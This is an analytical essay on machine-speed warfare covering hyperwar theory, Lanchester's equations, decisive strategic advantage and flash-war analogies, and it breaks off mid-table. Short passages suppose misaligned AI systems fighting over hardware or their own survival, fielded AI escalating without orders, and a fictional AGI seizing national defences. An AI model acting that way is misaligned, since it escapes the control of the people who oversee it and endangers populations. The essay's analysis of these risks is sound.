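# Machine-speed warfare and the prospect of very short, decisive wars between AI systems

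## Machine-speed war: what the terms mean and where they come from

Machine-speed warfare is fighting in which computers make most of the decisions, from spotting a target to firing at it, faster than a person could follow. Navies and air-defence units have relied on limited forms of it since the 1980s. Progress in artificial intelligence has led some military writers to expect much wider use, up to whole campaigns in which machines plan, shoot and adapt while people set the aims and watch. A few of these writers think such a war could end within hours or days. Others worry it would start by accident, and still others doubt it would be any shorter than earlier wars.

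### The decision cycle

Almost everyone in this debate borrows a model from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who helped develop the F-16 fighter. Boyd described combat as an OODA loop, in which a combatant observes the situation, orients (works out what the observations mean), decides on a response and acts. The action changes the situation, and the loop starts again. The side that completes the loop faster gains a growing advantage, because the slower side keeps responding to a situation that has already passed. Amir Husain, the founder of the AI company SparkCognition, writes in *AI is Shaping the Future of War* that each step contains smaller loops, so a war amounts to an enormous number of loops running side by side.

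A warship's defence against a missile is a simple example of a single loop. Suppose a missile flies just above the waves at about 300 metres a second, a little under the speed of sound. The curve of the Earth hides it from the ship's radar until it is about 27 kilometres away, which leaves about 90 seconds before it hits. The radar detects it (observe). The crew or a computer compares its speed, height and heading with those of an airliner or a friendly jet (orient). A person or a computer authorises a shot (decide). The ship launches an interceptor, which flies at perhaps 900 metres a second (act).

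If the crew needs 40 seconds to get through the first three steps, the missile is 15 kilometres away when the interceptor launches, and the two meet about 11 kilometres from the ship. If that shot misses, the missile arrives in 37 seconds, so the crew has no time for another 40 seconds of deliberation. If a computer finishes the same steps in two seconds, the interceptor launches when the missile is still 26 kilometres away and meets it at about 20 kilometres, which leaves time for several more tries.

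The example involves two kinds of time. Decision time is the time a combatant spends sensing, analysing, choosing and authorising. Delivery time is the time physical action takes, which here means the interceptor's flight and in a larger war includes movement, supply and repair. The computer cut decision time by a factor of twenty, but the time from detection to interception fell only from 52 seconds to 24, because the interceptor still had to fly, and it flew further than before.

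Outside air defence, delivery can take much longer than everything else. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the US-led coalition spent more than five months moving troops and equipment to the region. The fighting then lasted 43 days.

### Hyperwar and the battlefield singularity

The word "hyperwar" is older than military AI. According to Husain and John Allen, a retired US Marine Corps general, people used it in the Second World War to convey how many theatres were in action at once. American air-power theorists gave it a new meaning in the 1990s, which Richard Szafranski examined in Air University's *Parallel War and Hyperwar*. Their theory, developed mainly by the Air Force officer John Warden, treated an enemy state as five rings, with leaders at the centre, armed forces at the edge, and essential supplies, transport and the population in between. Older armies had to fight their way inwards one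 ring at a time, but aircraft could strike every ring together. The theorists called a war of such almost simultaneous strikes hyperwar.

The 1991 air campaign against Iraq became the standard example. *Hyperwar*, a study from soon afterward, counts more than 1,300 combat sorties in the first 24 hours. Szafranski doubted that the theory was new, since American planners had applied much the same logic to nuclear war for decades.

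The hyperwar of the 1990s did not require AI. It delivered force faster, but people still chose the targets, about as slowly as before. In the Air University chapter, Szafranski complained that the air tasking order, the document that matched aircraft to targets, took so long to produce that it directed attacks against an enemy that had changed since the planners studied it.

Allen and Husain gave "hyperwar" a new meaning in "On Hyperwar", a 2017 article in *Proceedings*, the magazine of the U.S. Naval Institute. They used it for war that machines wage with AI, as C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled, machine-waged future of conflict* (2017) reported. Their later book defines it more exactly as conflict in which human decision-making is almost entirely absent from the OODA loop, so that each cycle takes almost no time. They consider two consequences most important. Software can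 make any number of decisions without getting tired, so command stops being a bottleneck. It can also bring many weapons to bear on one point before the enemy can reinforce, which lets a small force beat a large one piece by piece.

At a talk summarised by NSI, an American research company, Allen defined hyperwar more loosely, as the acceleration of conflict through advancing technology. That definition would also cover the telegraph, so only the narrower one describes something new.

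Husain told C4ISRNET that AI would shrink the OODA cycle "to nothingness". Taken literally, this can only be true of decision time, since a drone still has to reach its target. He still expected commanders to supply intent and people to choose whether to start a war, and he warned that too little human control too soon would put safety at risk. Husain's company has built AI for piloting and simulated air combat, so he knows the technology first-hand and has a commercial interest in its adoption.

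Chinese military writers arrived at a similar idea. Kania (2017) surveyed Chinese-language sources in *Battlefield Singularity*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. She found that some thinkers in China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) anticipate a "singularity" on the battlefield, a point at which human thought can no longer keep up with the speed of decisions and the tempo of combat. This singularity is a threshold that a war crosses on its way to becoming hyperwar. The idea belongs to a larger Chinese forecast that today's "informatized" warfare, built on information technology, will give way to "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI matters as much as information technology does now.

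Kania did not present any of this as settled doctrine. She found no formal PLA strategy for AI, thought its officers probably disagreed with one another, and detected "perhaps irrational enthusiasm" in some of the writing. Much of the excitement came from a 2016 match in which AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. The PLA held high-level seminars on what the result meant for war, and one Chinese commentary likened the board to a battlefield.

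That comparison is weakest on speed. Go players take turns, so thinking faster earns no extra moves, and each move takes effect immediately. AlphaGo was good evidence that a machine can choose better moves than a champion when the rules are fixed and the whole board is visible, but it provided almost no evidence about a contest in which both sides act as fast as they can and every action takes time to have an effect.

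### Machines that already fire on their own

Weapons capable of a narrow form of machine-speed combat have been in service for more than forty years. In 1980 the US Navy began to equip its ships with Phalanx, a radar and gun on a single mount. Once the crew switches it to automatic, Phalanx searches for fast objects closing on the ship, works out which ones threaten it and opens fire without human approval. Aegis, a combat system that went to sea in 1983, has an automatic setting that does something similar with longer-range missiles. Officers set the criteria beforehand, and the system fires at whatever meets them unless somebody stops it. The US Army's Patriot air-defence system, from the same decade, lets its crew approve each engagement or leave the computer to proceed by itself.

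Navies and armies accepted these systems because the missiles left them little choice, as the 90-second example suggests, and because the job is narrow. Very few things other than missiles approach a warship at 300 metres a second, a few metres above the water. The system guards a small area, usually for a short time, and does not decide whom the ship is fighting. In a hyperwar, machines would make a much wider set of decisions, including which targets matter most, where to send forces, and how to respond when the enemy does something unexpected. Those decisions involve much less clear categories, and a good record at shooting down missiles is little evidence of how a machine would handle them.

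Three phrases describe the role people have in a machine's attacks. A person is *in the loop* when the machine needs that person's approval for each attack. A person is *on the loop* when the machine attacks by default and the person can only supervise and veto. People are *out of the loop* when no person can act in time.

In practice, whether a person has a veto depends more on how much time they have than on how the system is designed. An officer with a stop button who needs ten seconds to understand the display has no real veto over a computer that fires after two. Whether a person is in the loop also depends on which decision is meant. A captain who switches Phalanx to automatic is out of the loop for each burst of fire but still in it for the decision to use the gun. Similarly, in Husain's picture of hyperwar, people take part in the few large decisions but not in the thousands of small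 ones. How many large decisions people would keep may differ between countries. Kania thought the PLA would probably worry about controllability but might be more willing than the US military to take people out of the loop if that brought an advantage.

### Three different wars

Writers about AI and war often run together three situations that differ in who is fighting and why.

- **States fight each other with automated forces.** Machines make most of the decisions in combat, but they serve governments that chose the war and can, at least in principle, call it off.
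- **States lose control of the AI systems they field.** The governments are still the official parties to the war. Their systems, however, start attacks, widen them or carry on fighting in ways that nobody ordered.
- **Misaligned AI systems fight each other.** A misaligned system pursues goals that its makers and users did not intend. Two such systems might fight over computing hardware, energy or their own survival, with human states as allies, tools, bystanders or targets.

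Most published work concerns states with automated forces. Allen and Husain wrote about how the United States should prepare for its rivals. Kania limited her study to narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks, and excluded general AI. Husain called an AI with a "self-appointed goal" a caricature familiar from films about killer robots. Ben Zweibelson's *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged* comes closer to describing a war between machines. It describes a battlefield that human cognition can no longer cope with and wars that may remove people from direct involvement, though human populations could still be among the targets. Removing people from the fighting would not in itself give the machines their own reasons to fight.

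Applying conclusions about wars between states to wars between misaligned systems therefore requires an argument. Some conclusions should carry over easily. A missile flies no faster when a misaligned system launches it, so the limits on delivery time stay roughly the same, and a wrecked power station takes just as long to rebuild.

Theories of hyperwar also assume a commander who supplies intent and a government that can surrender, usually with a population whose suffering weighs on that choice. Two AI systems might have no equivalent of these. They would not need to wait for human authorisation, which would make them faster than any state that still requires it. Destroying an AI system's forces, or even the computers it runs on, might not defeat it if it keeps copies of itself elsewhere.

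### What makes a war decisive

A war is decisive, however long it takes, when the fighting leaves one side unable or unwilling to go on, so that the result lasts. The Second World War lasted six years and was decisive, since Germany and Japan surrendered and neither has gone back to war with the victors. Writers on machine-speed war easily confuse decisiveness with speed, often when they write about battles. The American Security Project, a think tank in Washington, imagines decisions that take seconds and battles that take minutes, but a war made up of such battles could still last for years.

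A war can be decisive on one question and leave the larger conflict open. The short Gulf War of 1991 decided who would rule Kuwait, but it settled much less than it seemed to at the time. After weeks of bombing, the coalition needed only 100 hours of ground fighting to drive a dug-in Iraqi army out of Kuwait, which has remained independent since. According to *Hyperwar*, the bombing of power stations and refineries hurt Iraqi civilians badly and left most of Saddam Hussein's military intact. The US State Department still considered that military strong enough to threaten Saudi Arabia, and in 1994 Iraq again moved forces to the Kuwaiti border. American and allied aircraft patrolled Iraqi skies for some twelve years, and in 2003 the United States invaded to remove the government that the first war had left in place.

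Szafranski argued in the Air University chapter that a fast and overwhelming attack can fail to bring surrender. The air-power theorists aimed to paralyse the enemy and assumed that paralysis would somehow amount to surrender. Losers tend to stop when they see that fighting on endangers something they value more than whatever the war is about, but bombing their communications can keep them from knowing how badly they are doing. If anything, machine speed would make the problem worse, since the losing side's leaders would have hours or less to find out that they had lost.

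Those who expect short wars believe that the side with the faster decision cycle could cripple its opponent before the opponent could respond effectively. Those who fear accidental wars, including the former Pentagon official Paul Scharre in *Hyperwar* (2023), expect machines that react to one another to carry the fighting beyond human control. Others expect long wars. *The Future of Conflict* (Hammes, 2016) argues that leaders have for centuries gone to war sure of a quick and decisive victory, and that new technology will not make wars brief.

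## The case for wars decided in hours or days

Leaders have often wrongly expected quick victories, which is a good reason to be suspicious of such predictions, but something relevant may have changed. In earlier wars, people made the decisions, so the number of decisions a staff could make in a day limited how much force an army could use at once. Those who expect very short wars argue that if software removes that limit, the side with the better software might do in an afternoon what used to take a campaign.

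James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, makes this argument in *Humanity's Last Order* (2026), an essay for Small Wars Journal. He claims that AI will run military operations entirely, at least in the decisive early battles, and that any military that keeps people in the loop, or even on the loop, will lose. He ties this to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do every cognitive task at least as well as a person. Lacey expects AGI by 2035 even if current forecasts are far too optimistic, and he thinks a version specialised in warfare would be enough and "may arrive before Christmas". Most of his argument can be assessed without knowing when AGI will arrive.

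### Fresher information and faster decisions

Suppose a truck-mounted rocket launcher stops, fires and drives off after ten minutes. The side hunting it needs 15 minutes to spot it, identify it, choose a weapon and get approval, and the weapon then flies for three minutes. The strike lands eight minutes after the launcher has left. If software cuts the 15 minutes to two, the strike lands after five minutes, while the launcher is still there.

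Cutting the 15 minutes to eight would have gained the hunters nothing, since the strike would still arrive a minute late. The launcher's crew could also cancel the whole improvement by learning to leave within four minutes. The outcome depends on how long the hunters' cycle takes compared with the time their target needs to change the situation. This threshold is one reason to expect sudden collapses. A side can be slightly too slow to hit anything and then, after a modest improvement, hit almost everything with the same weapons.

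As machines get faster, people take up a larger share of the decision cycle and are increasingly the obvious part to remove. Suppose sensing and analysis take nine minutes and a human decision takes one. If AI makes sensing and analysis a hundred times faster, the cycle falls from ten minutes to about 65 seconds, and the person accounts for more than 90% of it. A 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security outlet, describes this as a ceiling, because the cycle runs at human speed as long as a person sits at the "decide" step. An opponent willing to remove that person would not face the same ceiling.

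Cyberattacks fit the argument best, because code reaches its target almost as soon as someone sends it. The Cipher Brief cites the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker that measures the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack using it. The average fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. At that pace, waiting for a person to review each fix clearly puts defenders at risk. However, the tracker covers software flaws in general, so the trend is only weak evidence about how quickly an attacker could disable a military's defended networks.

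For physical attacks, Lacey relies mainly on Smart Maven, a US system that combines hundreds of data sources to help staff find and choose targets. He writes that it made targeting five times faster, that adding the AI model Claude brought another tenfold gain, and that this allowed the United States to plan and carry out more than 13,000 strikes in Iran in 38 days, or about 340 a day. These figures measure how fast a staff can produce targets, not how fast a campaign can defeat an enemy, and the strikes still went on for 38 days with targeting perhaps fifty times faster.

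Lacey thinks a person must still decide to start a war, because false alarms have brought the world close to nuclear war before. But he would let defensive systems respond to an attack without waiting for permission. Once the fighting starts, people contribute through the "commander's intent", a statement of aims and limits that he expects to run to tens of thousands of pages. Officers would write it in advance with AI help and test it in thousands of simulations. It would have to include any moral limits they wanted the machines to follow. The "last order" of his title refers to handing over this document.

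### An opening blow that falls everywhere

Speed would matter more if a commander could also handle many things at once, and Husain describes how software would make that possible. Military planners already estimate who would win a fight by comparing the strength of the two forces. Husain imagines dividing the battlefield into cells, each covering a small area for a short time, and calculating the balance of forces in every cell. Software that had practised against itself millions of times would then look for the smallest force that could do the most damage in each. A human commander could not follow thousands of changing cells, let alone act on them.

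Lacey describes how such a war might open. In the first seconds, software agents defend their own side's networks and attack the enemy's, while satellites do much the same in orbit. Thousands of swarms, each with thousands of drones, attack by air, sea and land. Some drones are sent only to draw fire and report what hit them and from where. Millions more follow, using this information to hit the most valuable targets, blind enemy sensors and clear a path for missiles and aircraft. If a swarm of 10,000 drones with ten targets loses 1,000 drones on the first, the software can reassign some of the rest. If the attack is going badly across a whole region, higher-level software can move forces elsewhere.

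Lacey also expects these systems to rewrite themselves during the war, so that by the end of the first day they may fight ten times better than they did at the start. This matters a great deal to his case because, if skill grows that quickly, a small early lead could become overwhelming before the slower side has learned anything.

No military has fought this way, and Lacey presents the scenario as plausible rather than certain. He compares its likely reception to that of Jan Bloch's predictions of industrial slaughter, which military professionals considered fantasy before the First World War. The comparison supports taking strange forecasts seriously, but Bloch predicted endless trench warfare, nearly the opposite of a war that ends in its opening battles. The scenario also requires a lot of drones. Ukraine makes about eight million a year, and a few waves of several million would use up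 roughly that many. Lacey replies that American industry, once geared up for war, could make hundreds of millions.

An opening attack can be decisive without destroying most of the enemy's weapons if it stops them working together. Chinese military writers have developed this idea in detail. According to Engstrom's RAND study *Systems Confrontation and System Destruction Warfare* (2018), they see war as a clash between "operational systems", which are networks of sensors, commanders, weapons and support. A side wins by paralysing the other's system, after which the enemy "loses the will and ability to resist". These writers drew this lesson largely from the American-led wars against Iraq in 1991 and Yugoslavia in 1999. Yugoslavia's government lost the 1999 war even though its army survived mostly intact.

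Engstrom lists four kinds of target in this literature:

- **The flow of information**, such as the data links that connect commanders to everyone else.
- **Essential functions**, including command, reconnaissance and firepower.
- **The physical network behind those functions**, which may take many precise strikes across a wide area.
- **The timing of the enemy's operations**, which an attacker can upset by surprise.

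Destroying a weapon just before it receives its order to fire is an example of the last kind. The enemy then has to notice the loss, find another weapon and go through the cycle again. A side can therefore gain an advantage in tempo by slowing its opponent, even if its own cycle gets no faster.

PLA writers express the underlying idea as a sum. In a well-connected force, one plus one makes more than two, but after enough damage to the connections it makes less than two. The US Army treats this as a current threat. *Systems Confrontation* (2025), from the Army's training command, TRADOC, explains how the PLA aims to disable its opponent's command, firepower, information, intelligence and support systems by attacking the critical points they depend on.

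The PLA's theory does not need AI, and much of it predates the recent interest in AI. AI would help with the parts hardest for human planners, such as working out which of thousands of connections matter most and striking many of them at once. But Engstrom stressed that much of the PLA's own system was still an aspiration, and that its thinkers were still debating how to carry out the theory. Wuthnow's *PLA Systems Attack*, a set of slides from the US National Defense University, adds that the theory assumes the attacker's own system keeps working. A force that relies on AI and constant data could itself be paralysed in the way the theory describes.

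### Lanchester's square law

Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, proposed a simple mathematical model of battle during the First World War. It shows clearly what speed can and cannot do. Call the two forces A and B, and let the same letters stand for the number of units each side has left. Each A unit destroys *a* enemy units per hour, and each B unit destroys *b* per hour. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, sets out the equations, which in this notation are:

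dA/dt = −*b*B

dB/dt = −*a*A

The rate at which A loses units equals the number of B units shooting multiplied by how quickly each one kills, and B's losses follow the same rule. Dividing the first equation by the second removes time and gives *a*A dA = *b*B dB. Integrating both sides shows that *a*A² − *b*B² stays constant throughout the battle. If it is positive at the start, only B can reach zero, so A wins. A force's strength is therefore the killing rate of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units, hence the name "square law".

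Suppose each side starts with 1,000 units. Each of B's units destroys 0.1 enemy units an hour, and each of A's destroys 0.4, because A's software finds and assigns targets four times as fast. At first, A loses 100 units an hour and B loses 400. After one hour A has about 919 units left and B has 617. After two hours A has 876 and B has 260. B reaches zero after about 2.7 hours, when A still has 866 units. A's units destroy targets only four times as fast as B's, but B loses more than seven times as many units because its fire weakens with each loss.

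When the two sides start with equal numbers and *a* is larger than *b*, the share of A that survives is √(1 − *b*/*a*), and the battle lasts artanh(√(*b*/*a*)) / √(*ab*) hours. The survivors depend only on the ratio of the two rates. Multiplying both rates by ten leaves that ratio alone and divides the time by ten:

| Killing rates per hour | How long the battle lasts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *a* = 0.4, *b* = 0.1 | 2.7 hours | A wins and keeps 87% |
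| Both sides ten times faster: *a* = 4, *b* = 1 | 16 minutes | A wins and keeps 87% |
| Only A ten times faster: *a* = 4, *b* = 0.1 | 15 minutes | A wins and keeps 99% |
| Equal rates: *a* = *b* = 0.1 | No end; both forces halve about every seven hours | Neither side wins |

If AI speeds up both sides equally, the battle gets shorter but the winner stays the same, and evenly matched sides destroy each other faster. AI helps one side win only if that side gains more from it than the other does.

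Numbers also count for more than speed in this model. B could cancel A's fourfold advantage in killing rate by starting with twice as many units, and with any more than that it would win. MacKay shows how a smaller force could still win, using an example in which one army has twice as many units as the other, but the smaller army's units are three times as effective. If all the units fight at once, the larger army wins. If the smaller army can split its opponent in half and fight the halves one after the other, it wins and keeps nearly 60% of its force. This is the mathematical version of Husain's claim that AI would let a small force outmass a larger one at critical points. Better coordination may therefore help a small force more than faster shooting does.

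The square law assumes that every unit can find and hit enemy units from the start, and that survivors switch to a new target as soon as the old one is destroyed. If the attackers know only the general area where the enemy is, they hit less often as fewer targets remain. Strength then grows only in proportion to numbers, and the enemy can halve the attackers' effectiveness by spreading out over twice the area. Long-range weapons, plentiful sensors and software that shares targets among thousands of drones would bring real fighting closer to the square law's assumptions, while hiding, dispersal and jamming would move it further away.

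The equations leave out much else. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) notes that the model describes two isolated forces without reinforcements. The equations also don't explain where the killing rates come from. *Unifying warfighting functions in mathematical modelling* (2023) partly addresses this by combining Lanchester's equations with a model in which each member of a command network moves through its own OODA loop. Performance in that model depends on how quickly individuals decide and how they are connected, which is consistent with the Chinese emphasis on cutting links.

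Lanchester's model also predicts real battles poorly. MacKay reports that researchers have fitted more flexible versions to battles such as Kursk and the Ardennes, but that the best-fitting values vary too much to be of much use in predicting any particular battle. The 2.7 hours in the example therefore follows from the numbers chosen and is not a forecast of how long a real battle would last. The model better supports the more general point that a one-sided advantage can compound quickly when most of both forces can reach each other.

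### Winning through a large technological lead

Some forecasts of short wars assume that one side has much better technology of every kind because it was first to build very capable AI, not just that it makes decisions faster than a similar opponent. The usual term for such a lead, *decisive strategic advantage*, comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A project has this advantage if its lead in technology and other resources is large enough for it to take complete control of the world.

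Bostrom thought the chance of one project gaining a decisive strategic advantage depends heavily on how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If that takes days or weeks, the first project would probably complete the transition before any rival began it. If it takes decades, several projects would probably stay close together. He also noted that a project with such an advantage might not use it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. Bostrom suggested that an AI system might have fewer reasons to hold back than a human government does. A rival that understood its position might also give in without fighting, so a decisive strategic advantage could settle a conflict without a war.

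Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, applied a similar idea to states in June 2024. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his book-length essay *Situational Awareness*, he compared superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) to the coalition's technological advantage in the 1991 Gulf War. By his account, the coalition barely matched Iraq in troops, tanks and artillery, but had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks.

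Aschenbrenner attributed this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. He argued that billions of automated scientists and engineers could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years in superintelligence, or even months if progress were fast enough, might give the same advantage. He expected the leader could destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they could fire. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones would sabotage weapons, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. He acknowledged that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow all this down.

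The Gulf War is good evidence that a large enough lead can make a battle extremely one-sided, but much weaker evidence about the length of a war. The 100-hour ground war came only after weeks of bombing and months of preparation. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, so the war is no evidence of whether a technological lead could disarm a nuclear state. Most of Aschenbrenner's argument is about what happens before the war. The leader would first have to turn its inventions into factories, drones and interceptors, which he expected to take years in most versions of his scenario. The exception is a lead in hacking, which might need little new hardware.

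Aschenbrenner was writing a forecast, and he stood to gain if people believed it. Lawfare noted at the time that he expected AGI as soon as 2027 and was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on his thesis. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, later compared the essay with events and found its account of computing and energy trends more convincing than its political predictions. The Gulf War comparison concerns what would happen after someone builds superintelligence, so checking the essay's near-term forecasts cannot confirm it.

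### What the case has to assume

A short war with a clear winner requires one side to stay faster until the fighting ends. Lacey accepts that victory may depend on the enemy's self-improving AI failing to keep pace. Marine Corps University's *Strong Artificial Intelligence* includes a fictional scenario in which the enemy's AI does keep pace. An American AGI takes control of US defences on 27 May 2030. Within 12 hours, a Chinese AGI decides that this is an almost certain threat and responds across the world, and the two systems destroy each other. The scenario doesn't show that such a war is likely, but the war it describes is about as short as Lacey's and has no winner.

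The faster side must also be able to reach its targets. Most large militaries, including the PLA, work hard to prevent this. According to Engstrom, the PLA plans to have many spare command posts spread across the battlefield, with the most important often underground and others able to move. So the PLA, whose writers developed the theory of paralysing an enemy's system, has designed its own command system to survive such an attack. This does not settle whether any state or AI system could survive a well-planned first strike, but the strike would have to find most of these posts and break the links between them.

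Finally, the loser must be unable to keep fighting. Lacey concedes that the loser of the opening battles may refuse to accept defeat, that both sides may run out of drones and missiles before either wins, and that the AI systems may collapse when they meet something their training did not cover. In any of these cases, he expects the war to return to soldiers taking and holding ground. He quotes the historian T. R. Fehrenbach, who wrote that Americans had to relearn this in Korea in 1950, five years after Hiroshima. Lacey therefore still wants the United States to keep a large and well-trained conventional force, though he expects its job to be much easier if the machines have already won the opening battles.

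## The case for wars that start and spread by accident

Lacey expects machines to fight the war but a person to decide to start it. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, worries that a war could begin without anyone deciding to start it. In a flash war, automated systems start or widen the fighting by reacting to each other before people can step in. The name comes from the "flash crashes" of financial markets, in which trading programs drive prices down within minutes and people work out why afterwards.

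### Systems that meet for the first time in a crisis

Suppose two rival states patrol a disputed strait with armed drones. State A's drones fly out to meet anything that comes within five kilometres. State B's drones jam the radio links of anything that flies straight at them. A's drones treat jamming as the start of an attack, since an attacker would probably jam first, and they open fire. B's drones and its missile batteries on shore fire back. Each rule is a sensible precaution by itself, but if one of B's drones drifts off course, together they could turn a navigation error into a missile exchange within a minute or two.

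Neither military could easily have found the problem beforehand. Each can test its drones against copies of themselves or against its best guess at the enemy's software, but rivals keep their systems' rules secret, so the real systems may first interact in a crisis. Scharre said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that even systems that work well in testing could interact with the enemy's in ways nobody expects.

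Scharre also thinks that fixed rules lose the room for judgment that human orders allow. A government can tell its officers to defend themselves without starting a war, and they will do their best to work out what that means in the situation they face. He suspects that adding a lot of autonomy to something like the Cuban Missile Crisis would have made it more brittle. He accepts that AI systems may learn to judge the consequences of their actions as people do, but he would rather not rely on it.

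Militaries might automate anyway because they fear being slower than a rival, and this competition could push both sides towards systems that neither trusts. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors' machines made bad decisions but made them faster. Scharre thinks large-scale machine control may take several decades, and he says US officers still strongly prefer to keep people in the loop.

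### The crash of 6 May 2010

The best-documented example of programs setting each other off is the 2010 flash crash in US financial markets. The staffs of two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed it in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited version of their summary. Much of the summary concerns the E-Mini, a contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

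Investors were already nervous that day about Greece's debts. By 2:30 in the afternoon, the value of buy orders waiting in the E-Mini market had fallen from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. It used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Some months earlier, the company had made a similar sale using a mix of manual trading and programs that took account of price, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. This time the program finished in about 20 minutes.

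High-frequency trading firms, whose programs buy and sell in fractions of a second and rarely hold much for long, probably bought the first batch of contracts. They soon wanted to sell them, but there were few other buyers, so they began trading contracts with one another. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings.

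The selling program, which had already sold faster as volume rose, could not distinguish this churn from real demand. If 20,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, its rule was to sell 1,800 in the next. If trading among the fast firms pushed the volume to 60,000, it would sell 5,400, even if nobody new wanted to buy. Between 2:41 and 2:45:27 the price fell by more than 5%, including 1.7% in the last 15 seconds. By then the waiting buy orders were worth about $58 million, less than 1% of that morning's level.

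At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. Duffy (2010), testifying to the US Senate for the exchange, said that the price had just dropped 12.75 points in about half a second. When trading resumed, prices steadied and soon began to recover, even as the fund's program kept selling until about 2:51. The pause therefore worked without removing the seller, by breaking the feedback between the programs and giving buyers a few seconds to return.

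Pauses did not help everywhere. Many firms had programmed their systems to stop trading after a sharp price move, and when a lot of them stopped at about the same time, buyers for some individual shares disappeared. A few trades went through at a cent a share and others at $100,000. After the market closed, the exchanges and the industry's own regulator cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices 60% or more away from the shares' 2:40 level.

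The 2010 account also missed a contributor. In a spoofing case the CFTC announced in *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), a British trader admitted adding to an extreme imbalance of orders that day. Spoofing means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them so that others misjudge supply and demand. If anything, his deception makes the crash a better guide to war, because an enemy would have good reason to feed false signals to the other side's machines.

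### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The 2010 crash involved several programs reacting to one another. On 1 August 2012, a single faulty program lost more than $460 million for Knight Capital, a firm that handled about a tenth of US share trading. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) explains what went wrong.

When Knight updated the software on eight servers, a technician missed one. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the update happened to reuse the switch that turned the old code on. The old code had once counted the shares it bought and stopped when a customer's order was complete, but in 2005 Knight had moved the counting step elsewhere without retesting the rest. The server therefore kept sending orders, turning 212 customer orders into four million trades in about 45 minutes.

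Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails identifying the error, but the messages were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. At the opening, senior staff saw huge positions building up, but their monitoring tool lagged behind the trading and did not display the firm's limits. Knight had no procedure for such an emergency, and the system stayed connected to the market while technicians looked for the fault. An officer supervising automated weapons could similarly have time to press the stop button but not be sure that they should.

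### Where the comparison with war holds

Trading firms and militaries both hide their software from competitors, gain from reacting first, and have to release systems into environments they cannot fully reproduce in tests. These similarities make it plausible that two sets of sensible military rules could interact badly, and the flash-war argument rests mostly on that possibility.

The comparison does not extend to how the 2010 crash ended. The exchange ran the market in which the contracts traded, so it could stop every participant at once, including those who wanted to continue. After the crash, regulators extended this power to individual shares. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes a rule that halts trading in a share for five minutes if its price moves 10% within five minutes. Even in finance, nobody had complete control, and CME Group (2010), which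 owns the Chicago exchange, urged regulators to require similar pauses in other markets.

Scharre notes in *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018) that battlefields have no such fail-safes. Both enemies would have to agree to any pause, and each would suspect the other of using it to reload. The exchanges could also cancel the worst trades that evening, but nobody can cancel a missile strike. A trading firm can usually stop trading and accept a loss, but a military that stops firing while its enemy keeps firing may lose its forces.

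Markets are more dangerous than battlefields in that trading programs can pass the same contracts back and forth without limit, at almost no cost, while drones have to fly to their targets and missiles run out. A flash war would probably have to pause for supplies at some point, although it could do a lot of damage first.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Automated weapons have already killed people by mistake. Scharre mentions the US Army's Patriot batteries, which fired on friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March a Patriot shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both men aboard. The system's computer had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars, and the crew had about a minute to decide whether to trust the classification. Ten days later, the Army shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that Patriot equipment had mistaken for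 a ballistic missile, killing the pilot.

Between these two incidents, on 24 March, an American F-16 pilot received a warning that a radar had locked on to his aircraft. He fired a missile at the radar, which turned out to belong to a Patriot battery. Nobody was hurt. Of the three incidents, this one most resembles a small flash war, because one side's sensor triggered the other side's weapon, although a person fired it.

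None of these mistakes spread, because everyone involved was on the same side and could sort them out by radio or telephone. They are good evidence that automated identification can fail under time pressure, even with a crew nominally in charge, but weaker evidence about escalation between enemies. If the Tornado had belonged to a hostile country not yet at war, its government would have had to decide what the shooting meant, and automated defences might have fired back before it could decide.

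### Two sides that would both rather not fight

Thomas Schelling, an American economist, described how an unwanted war could start without any weapon malfunctioning. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) he imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and finds a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the householder may worry that the burglar will shoot, if only because the burglar worries that the householder will. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

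The following table applies the idea to two states. The numbers are invented and represent losses, so lower is better.

| | B waits | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A loses 0, B loses 0 | A loses 100, B loses 20 |
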